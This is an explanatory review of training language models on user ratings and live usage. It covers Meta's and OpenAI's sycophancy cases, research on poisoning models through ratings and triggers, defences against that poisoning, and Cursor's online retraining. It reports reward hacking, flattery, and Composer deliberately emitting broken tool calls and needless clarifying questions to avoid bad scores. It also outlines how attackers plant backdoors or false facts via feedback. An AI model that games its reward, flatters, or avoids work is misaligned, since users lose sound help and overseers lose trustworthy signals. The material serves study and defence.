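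The goodbyes are an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. People often left a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest Love weight began ending conversations that users had not finished, and it answered a series of meaningless messages with repeated farewells. Even the version with the lower weight answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

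The test confirmed that models will exploit whatever earns approval. The researchers reported a more cheerful tone, but no lies or special treatment of vulnerable people. They looked for changes by reading samples and using software that measures how positive a text is, and acknowledged that these methods were too crude to catch subtle changes. The methods could easily have missed harmful advice given to 2 per cent of users. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where such advice could matter most.

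### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that its praise was absurd. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The model also validated people's doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

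OpenAI had made several changes at once to make better use of user feedback, improve the model's use of memory and include fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

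The worked example suggests how changes that pass separate tests could cause problems when combined. With user ratings at 20 per cent of the weight, the correct answer scores 0.80 and the wrong answer 0.66. A developer who separately tested a second signal with the same bias and weight would also see the correct answer score higher. With both signals in use, the primary reward's weight falls to 60 per cent, and the wrong answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.70.

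Before the launch, the model did well on *offline evaluations*, which use fixed sets of questions. It also did well in an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the good results from users, which it later said was a mistake.

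*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a more specific warning. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem, but in both, testers were uneasy and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers.

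The reporters also found that teams inside the company had a simpler explanation, which was that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither explanation comes with a published experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way for the first time. But OpenAI's first statement mentions learning from these ratings as part of its usual practice, so the new part may have been the separate reward signal.

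By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Changing the instructions was quicker, but OpenAI has since noted that instructions affect a model's answers less than further training does.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, not all of them during the few days of the April update. These cases can't establish how much harm training on ratings caused.

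### Flattery before preference tuning

Models can be sycophantic without any training on ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether three small models adopted users' opinions, abandoned correct answers when challenged, and flattered people who asked for personal advice. The models' developers had released copies from each stage of training. Before preference tuning, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were at least 92 per cent as high as afterwards. Preference tuning raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

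These models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, not from chatbot users' thumbs ratings, so the results don't rule out ratings as a cause in ChatGPT's case. They do support OpenAI's caution about blaming one change. Yang and colleagues also found that the training datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy were collections of example answers, so a developer could remove user ratings altogether and still have a model that flatters.

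Sycophancy also makes an assistant a poor judge of corrections. When Yang and colleagues disputed answers about mathematics and medicine, the finished models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 43 to 68 per cent of cases. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kim and Khashabi, who found that casually worded feedback, even unexplained, sways models more than formal criticism. If a technician wrongly insists that the sensor caused E-41, the assistant may agree, but a validator shouldn't count that agreement as evidence.

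### The case for using ratings

Ratings can still reveal failures that a developer's tests miss. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals that exposed the problem with the April update within days. The small group in the A/B test had liked the new model, but after the full release, users complained plainly about its flattery. Without that feedback, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to notice.

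Meta's results also show that ratings contain information about what people want. Across ten earlier versions of its assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from real users, where 1 would be a perfect match. Meta could therefore estimate before a release whether people would like a new version less. New users who gave more Love reactions were also more likely to be active in their second week. A rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8 per cent higher odds, after the researchers adjusted for first-day use. This doesn't show that better answers brought people back, since those who already liked the assistant might have been more likely both to give Love reactions and to return.

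Investigating a bad rating, as Bosch's staff do, is safer than feeding it directly into training. An expert who looks into a thumbs-down on the connector answer may find that the advice was right and only the wording was curt.

A company that trains on user ratings can require answers to meet a quality standard before their popularity counts. Han and colleagues suggest something similar, though they have not tested it. In the worked example, a minimum primary score of 0.8 would exclude the wrong answer, however much users liked it. But if the primary reward were mistakenly 0.85 for that answer, it would pass and could still win on popularity, so the method depends on how well the developer can judge answers without asking users.

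### OpenAI's promises and their effect

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try new models early, and publish more about each update. In its first statement, it had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

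A sycophancy test has to distinguish flattery from deserved agreement, or it will penalise a model for correctly telling people they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one approach, in which annotators or software label how valid each user's claim is, how high the stakes are and how open the question is. The grader can then tell whether the assistant should have agreed.

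The best evidence of improvement is from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were less common by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. A model can learn to please a sycophancy grader much as it can learn to please users, so the figures would be more convincing if people outside OpenAI had graded the replies.

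Some outside evidence supports this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its standards for sensitive conversations. These results concern distress more than everyday flattery. Some users complain that ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, but the five informal tests in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* did not support that complaint.

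For GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the model even from internal use. OpenAI described it among its protections against harmful cyber actions, so it is only weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a flattering model.

The commercial pressure to please users remains. Some people found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI now lets people choose among several personalities, including a friendly one.

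Long-term satisfaction is also hard to turn into a reward. Han and colleagues warn that outcomes such as continued use of an assistant are much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are. Measuring return visits might not have stopped the April update either, because people who had the flattering version in the A/B test were more likely to return to it daily, according to four OpenAI employees.

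## Hostile users poison models through ratings, 2024 to 2026

A hostile user can rate answers in order to change what a model tells other people. The people whose ratings helped to make GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 had no such aim. Research since 2024 has weakened two reasons for considering deliberate manipulation a minor risk. The first is that one person's ratings would have little effect among millions of others. The second, which the research has weakened more, is that a rating only judges an answer the model has already given, so it seemed able to change a model's manner but not to teach it a false fact. On that reasoning, the sensor dealer could press thumbs-up all day without the assistant ever learning that E-41 always means a dead sensor.

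### Attackers who could write the answers

The early experiments let the attacker do more than rate responses. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024), short for feedback data injection, studied coding assistants that learn from how programmers respond to suggestions. A programmer can accept, dismiss or correct the suggested code, and the operator may save the corrected version as an example of good code. The attacker needs only ordinary accounts, or bots, opted in to data sharing. By rewriting the code before the system saves it, the attacker can control what the system learns.

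The researchers attacked two systems they had built from published designs. One retrieved users' earlier corrections and added them to the prompt for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers planted corrections containing hidden instructions, and the model then suggested code that ran remote commands or displayed spam. The other system kept retraining its model on feedback, and a small number of planted samples taught it to suggest insecure code and malicious software libraries.

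Earlier attackers had to plant bad code in public repositories and hope that a developer would collect it for training. Attackers who use feedback can target a particular product, check after its next update whether the attack worked, and try again. Sun and colleagues found existing defences ineffective. Some coding systems discard samples with syntax errors, for instance, but malicious code can have valid syntax. Feedback can even train the filter that is supposed to block insecure code.

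Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, instead let the attacker edit part of the dataset used for preference tuning. To promote a brand or political subject, the attacker rewrote the preferred answers in 3 per cent of the data to mention it, and added a *trigger*, in this case a short everyday phrase, to the questions. The aim was to make the model mention the name whenever the phrase appeared and otherwise behave normally. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a *backdoor*.

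The trigger's effect varied widely across 22 models. Averaged over four names, it made one model mention the name less than 1 percentage point more often, and another 82 points more often, than a clean model did. The effect did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the increase was 8 points for the smallest, 78 for the one with 14 billion weights and 54 for the one with 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it was 67 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. A developer would therefore have to test each model separately.

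### An attacker with only prompts and ratings

In 2025 researchers described an attack that requires only the ability to send prompts and rate the model's replies, as any chatbot user can. The attacker words a request so that the model replies with either a true statement or a false one, more or less at random, then gives the false one a thumbs-up or the true one a thumbs-down. When the operator trains the model on these ratings, it becomes more likely to give the false statement, even in answer to a plain question.

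This probably works because the choice is random. In the simplest kind of training on rewards, a thumbs-up pushes the model towards one of two answers with a force proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model would have given that answer anyway. If the prompt dictates the answer, *p* might be 0.99 and the push only 0.01. If both answers are equally likely, the push is 0.5, or fifty times as strong. Nothing in the prompt makes the rewarded answer more likely than the other, so training has to make the claim itself more likely. The model uses the same weights to answer ordinary questions, and some of the new preference carries over to them. The researchers measured this carry-over but did not establish its cause.

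They trained Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, using KTO, the training method from the 2024 experiments on flattery. In most of their tests, they gave the model prepared true and false answers and recorded which one it assigned the highest probability.

| False content | Poisoned ratings | Ordinary ratings | Chose the false answer without poisoning | Chose it after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
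| An invented fact | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack |
| Fake financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

For the invented fact and the news, the model chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The rise from 5 to 51 per cent therefore means that the model went from rarely choosing the invented fact to choosing it about as often as chance. The poisoned model chose the fake news well above chance, but the unpoisoned model had already chosen the false headlines nearly a third of the time. An attacker with full control of the training examples raised the score for the invented fact to 97 per cent.

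Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at about 60 per cent throughout, so an operator who watched only the model's overall ability would have noticed nothing.

A later version of the research added weaker results. When the model answered in its own words, its answers about invented facts barely changed. A model can assign a higher probability to a false sentence than to a true one and still never write it, so users would never see it. The attack also had a much smaller effect when the researchers repeated it with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common form of preference tuning that learns from pairs of answers to the same question.

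These experiments show that ratings can teach a model false facts as well as manners, but they don't show that anyone could do this to ChatGPT. The researchers used one small model, a handful of false claims and a simulated training process. Commercial developers use larger models and may already filter such ratings, though they seldom publish how. The ordinary ratings in the experiments were also about unrelated subjects, so no honest user contradicted the false claim. On a public assistant, many people would ask about the Federal Reserve and mark down a false report about it. Far fewer would ask about E-41, so the dealer's ratings might go unopposed.

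The invented fact also took a tenth of all the ratings, and the insecure code took 40 per cent, which are large shares for a single user. Nobody supplies that much of ChatGPT's feedback, but one person gave about 30 per cent of the feedback in Adobe's early trial. A small company that trains directly on its users' ratings is a more plausible victim than OpenAI.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

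If an attack's success depends on the share of ratings that are hostile, an attacker who needs 1 per cent must supply 100 ratings in a pool of 10,000 and 10,000 in a pool of a million. If it depends on the number of hostile ratings, 100 are enough in either pool, and having more ratings does not protect a popular assistant.

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data comes from training documents, not ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked on every size of model with 250, which made up 0.0035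 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest one's.

The same pattern appeared when researchers trained finished models on example answers, some of which taught the models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The attack through ratings partly fits this pattern. With 1,000 poisoned ratings, the model chose the fake news 85 per cent of the time when there were 2,000 ordinary ratings and 73 per cent when there were 10,000. Fu and colleagues found that the effect grew with the poisoned share, but their results can't show whether the share or the number was responsible, because in a dataset of fixed size a larger share is also a larger number.

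There are good reasons to doubt that 250 ratings would do what 250 documents did. The attacker wrote those documents in full, whereas a rater can only reward what the model produces. The documents also relied on a trigger that doesn't appear in clean text, so no amount of clean text contradicted them. Ratings that reward a false claim about a common subject would be offset by honest ratings on that subject, which become more numerous as the number of users grows. Extra training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any backdoor planted in a model's first training would survive the later stages that turn it into an assistant.

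*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker may need to add a large amount of preference data to mislead a model. A given number of poisoned ratings probably has the most effect on obscure claims and rare phrases, where there is little honest feedback to outweigh them. For everyday questions, an attacker probably still needs to supply a substantial share of the ratings.

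### Limiting what one account can do

Some of the most practical defences come from research on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and their votes produce a public ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests limiting how often each account can vote, for example to the median user's rate. If an operator accepted five ratings per account, an attacker would need 50 accounts to submit 250.

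Such a limit makes an attack harder without requiring anyone to judge users' opinions. Half of all users are by definition more active than the median, so the limit also affects honest people who give a lot of feedback and who may know the product best.

An operator can also look for accounts that act together. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes watching for signs such as a 400 per cent jump in five-star ratings from one region, or ratings that arrive at fixed intervals. It reports no false alarm rate for these signs. If a batch of pumps fails at one plant, thirty technicians on the same network may rate the E-41 answer within an hour, and their ratings would look much like an attack. Such signs are therefore better grounds for investigating ratings than for deleting them automatically.

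### Removing people who disagree

Other filters use the votes themselves. The leaderboard research proposes flagging users whose preferences differ from most people's. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tests a filter that discards votes that are unlikely given the chatbots' past results. Suppose chatbot A has won 90 per cent of its comparisons with chatbot B, and the filter discards votes for the underdog whenever the favourite's win rate is above 85 per cent. It will then discard every vote for B, including honest ones, so B can't catch up through these comparisons even if its developer improves it. The paper concludes that a thorough defence against vote rigging is difficult.

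Filters like this are a particular problem for corrections. If most technicians give "replace the sensor" a thumbs-up, the one who gives it a thumbs-down because the real fault was a corroded connector will look like an outlier.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such filters remove the wrong people. It used two sets of answers in which earlier checks had identified the spammers. Spammers made up 19 of the 123 people who judged harmful language in one set, and 40 of the 207 who answered a survey about online work in the other. Three common filters often removed people who honestly disagreed with the majority. Removing fewer than 5 per cent of the raters worked best, and beyond that every filter moved the average answer further from that of the honest raters. On the survey, no filter ever classified people more accurately than treating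 everyone as honest.

Most of the spammers answered much like everybody else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, but the filters were better at catching random answers. An attacker who rates normally most of the time and lies about a single subject should be even harder to detect. BlenderBot's troll filters had already failed against simulated users who all told the same kind of lie.

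When attackers are rare, even a good filter removes mostly honest raters. Suppose 50 of 10,000 raters are hostile. A filter that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else removes 40 attackers and about 300 honest raters. If those 300 share a dialect, a disability or an unusual type of machine, the model loses most of what it could have learned from them.

Removing inconsistent raters has a drawback too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people who judged more consistently also rated content as more harmful, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The paper finds that inconsistency doesn't simply identify bad raters, and it leaves open whether removing them improves the reward model.

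*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) got the best results from its models after removing 20 to 30 per cent of the data, which seems to support much heavier filtering. But it removed individual comparisons of answers, not people, and judged success by the quality of the model's replies, whereas Fleisig and colleagues wanted to preserve the range of honest opinion. A developer could reasonably discard many comparisons about arithmetic, where one answer is wrong, and very few about whether a joke is offensive.

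### Making training harder to sway

A developer can limit how much any one rater can change the result, without deciding who is honest. Suppose five people use a number to say how much detail they want, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The mean and the median are both 4. If the last person exaggerates and says 26, the mean rises to 8, but the median stays at 4.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to preference training. They prove that a single rater who misreports preferences can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Their own method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes a median and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Under certain assumptions, raters then have little to gain from lying.

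The drawback is that a median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If three technicians slightly prefer short answers and two badly need the safety steps, the median favors short answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without extra assumptions, any method that fully protects against strategic raters can, in the worst case, do *k* times worse for the group than the best possible model, where *k* is the number of raters. With 20 raters, it might achieve only a twentieth of the possible benefit. Their own method is also hard to apply because it needs enough varied feedback from each person to estimate that person's preferences, and most users of an assistant rate almost nothing.

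*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence against an attacker who reverses which of two answers people preferred. In the simple models it analyses, the effect of a reversal depends only on how much the numerical representations of the two answers differ, so a developer can calculate in advance which comparisons would do the most damage if reversed. The method removes the *K* most dangerous comparisons or gives them less weight, where *K* is the largest number of reversals the developer expects.

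The researchers made the test deliberately severe by reversing 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons, then measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker had reversed the most dangerous comparisons, removal cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal did much less against an attacker steering the model towards a chosen target. Adding it to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point cut the distance from 0.130 to 0.118.

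This defence doesn't label any user as malicious, but it discards honest comparisons along with reversed ones, and it removes the comparisons the model would have learned most from. When the attack is small, losing that data can do more harm than the attack. The developer also has to guess *K*, and the mathematical guarantee fails if the guess is too low, while more honest feedback is wasted if it is too high.

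Two other approaches are further from everyday use. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates guaranteed limits on the damage from an attacker who adapts while a system is learning, and tests the method on a simple reward model trained on helpfulness scores. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each piece of feedback changed a reward model, which can help expose biased raters but requires a lot of computation for large models.

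### Checking the model before release

A *held-out check* tests a new model on questions that the developer has kept out of its training. General questions aren't enough, because knowledge scores stayed steady in the attack through ratings. Questions without the trigger won't reveal a backdoor either. The check has to cover subjects that someone would profit from distorting, such as medicines, investments, software security and spare parts.

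One way to do this is to ask the old and new models the same questions and have people review every answer that changed in substance. Reviewers would then see the dealer's false claim if the questions covered E-41. They would also see the technician's correction, because it changes the answer too, and a reviewer who trusted the old model would be inclined to reject it.

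## Models are retrained on live use, 2025 to 2026

By March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, was releasing a retrained model as often as every five hours, though reviewing every answer that changed between two versions of a model can take people days. Cursor trained the model on how users responded to its work, and judged the results partly by whether users kept the model's code and whether their next message was a complaint.

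Such implicit feedback is far more plentiful than ratings, but somebody has to interpret it. For example, a technician who asks about fault E-41 twice in a week may have received bad advice or may have two faulty pumps.

### Complaints in the next message

The crudest method checks the user's next message for particular words. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that subtracts a point for a word such as "incorrect" or "redo" and adds up to one point for a word such as "thanks" or "continue". If the list contained only those four words, "Thanks, but the fault came back" would count as praise. The system uses the scores to update a profile of the user, not the model's weights, but a developer could also use them as rewards.

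Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used a language model to read the messages instead. They studied two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat's users shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models, while LMSYS's users had come to Chatbot Arena to compare models. The researchers first labelled 109 conversations by hand, counting praise as positive feedback and four things as negative: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out. Later in a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

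GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. For every 100 messages with feedback, it would therefore find 36 and wrongly flag about 23 others.

Liu and colleagues tested whether users' complaints could improve a model. They collected conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a better answer to the original request, with or without seeing the complaint. For comparison, it also wrote new answers to randomly chosen requests. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 examples of each kind. They also used KTO to train directly on the answers that users had praised or criticised.

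The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer, more detailed ones from real users. Another model graded the answers, and WildBench scores can be negative.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
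| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Mistral improved mostly by copying a stronger model, and this worked even with random requests. Using the content of the complaints helped both Mistral and Vicuna on the short questions but hurt both on the detailed ones. With the LMSYS conversations, it helped only Vicuna on the short questions and again hurt both on the detailed ones.

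One possible reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that this training encourages a model to guess at unstated wishes. For example, if one user wanted a pasta recipe to be vegan, the model may learn to make recipes vegan without being asked. Such guesses can help when a request is vague, but they get in the way when the user has already specified what they want.

Praise can also mislead. In the LMSYS conversations, some users praised the model for going along with harmful requests, to encourage it to continue. Users also complain when a model rightly refuses. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 reactions from WildChat and corrected 572 complaints of this kind, about 0.3 per cent of the data. This small correction raised the rate at which the reward model scored a justified refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. But on harmless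 requests, where the reward model should favour the helpful answer, its accuracy fell from 97 to 72 per cent.

Noisy user messages can still be useful for training. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's original answer with what the same model would have written after reading the user's next message, and trains it towards the second. Training on WildChat conversations this way improved the model's ability to follow instructions without harming its other abilities. Using the model's own revised answers may help because they are closer to what it already writes than another model's answers are.

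### Learning from the code people keep

Programmers' actions are often easier to interpret than their messages, because they need working code whatever they say about it. Cursor first used live training for Tab, a feature that suggests the next edit as someone types. The user presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

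0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model therefore learns to show nothing when the chance is below 25 per cent. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. People accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the missing suggestions were mostly ones they would have rejected.

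A user's inaction is harder to interpret than a key press. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. The model is therefore trained as if the suggestion was bad even when the user only stopped to answer the phone.

A rejection also doesn't show what the model should have written. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested at Tencent Cloud, that gets this from the programmer's finished code. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer has finished working between those two points, it saves the code there. A language model cuts this down to the piece the programmer needed at the time, and a checking step removes faulty code and passwords. The assistant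 then trains on the result as the right answer.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Outside users accepted 37.6 per cent of the new model's suggestions and 25.0 per cent of the old one's. These are large gains, but they measure how well the model predicts what programmers will keep, which isn't always good code. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have kept a quick hack, and they can't yet reliably tell one from a proper solution.

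### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's Composer model handles longer jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Cursor trains it first on simulated tasks, but a simulated computer is much easier to build than a simulated user, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Even the computer can be unconvincing. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes work out that it is running in a fake environment. Live training avoids both problems by using real projects and real people:

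1. The editor records how people respond to the current version of the model. Each round covers billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
2. Software converts the responses into rewards. Cursor hasn't published the full formula, but part of it depends on the edits the model makes.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
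4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests and looks for any significant drop in performance.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the next round begins.

One of the tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from the work of the company's own engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 181 changed lines per task and a median description of only 390 characters. The test should therefore detect when a new version is worse at large, vaguely worded jobs, but it might not detect a new habit that annoys beginners.

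Cursor has good reason to hurry, because its training method estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the model's average reward, and the estimate is only valid for actions that the same model took. In a common form of the method, training encourages an action if its reward is above the model's average and discourages it otherwise. Suppose an edit earned 0.5 when the model's average was 0.4. Training should encourage that edit. If the model's average has since risen to 0.6, the same edit is now below average, and encouraging it would make the model worse. Old data also contains no reactions to habits the model has picked up since.

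Meta tested the value of fresh data for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026) trained two copies of a model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first copy scored 10.6 per cent higher on a measure of user engagement. Both copies wrote new replies during training, so the test shows the benefit of fresh conversations, not fresh replies. Reusing old replies would probably have done more harm.

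With a five-hour cycle, nobody can read much of the data before the model trains on it. Meta had planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large batches for that reason. Frequent releases also let attackers check sooner whether their poisoning worked.

Cursor tested live-trained versions of Composer 1.5 on people who let the editor choose a model for them. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor published no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error. If these are relative changes, a starting rate of 80 lasting edits per 100 would have risen to about 82, and a starting rate of 10 complaints per 100 replies would have fallen to about 9.7.

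The gain in speed is the largest and the easiest to interpret. More edits could last because the code is better, or because the model attempts only easy edits. Cursor had seen Composer avoid risky ones.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer uses tools by writing calls, short commands in a fixed format. At first Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid call, presumably because the call looked like a technical failure. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not receive a bad score.

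An example with invented numbers shows why a broken call could be the better choice. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 30 per cent chance of success. An honest attempt then scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. The model couldn't learn this directly from broken calls, because they were discarded. More likely, training kept making honest attempts at hard tasks less common, and broken calls took their place. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would now score −1, so an honest attempt would be the better choice. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

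The second fault was harder to see. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because its reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Tab's reward had also been zero when it made no suggestion, but that was useful because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing, whereas someone who asks Composer to fix a bug still needs the fix.

Some of these questions were worth asking, and Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking more questions, so the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the fall because it was monitoring that share, and it changed the reward until the share stabilised.

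Meta's data had the opposite bias. Nie and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up to final answers but seldom to clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up scored long answers above clarifying questions. Trained on data with either bias, a maintenance assistant would misjudge when to ask which connector the pump has.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more chances to cheat, because any step between the user and the reward may contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempt to cheat in effect serves as a bug report.

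Cursor's own faults only partly support this argument. In both cases the reward favoured the bad behaviour, so any user annoyance was either missing from the score or given too little weight. Somebody at Cursor discovered the needless questions by watching a separate measurement. The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves.

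The case for retraining on live use is most convincing when failures show quickly. Code that doesn't run annoys a programmer within minutes, and Composer usually gets a reaction to an edit within an hour. A security flaw in code that runs well may draw no reaction, as the upvotes for insecure answers on Stack Overflow suggest.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when users can't see whether a task has succeeded. Small models served simulated airline, retail and telephone customers, and trained every night on the day's successes, which a second model identified from the customers' reactions. The customers couldn't see the database where the model was supposed to change their bookings and orders, and they often thanked it after it had failed. The second model correctly recognised their thanks as sincere, but 80 per cent of the "successes" it selected were failures.

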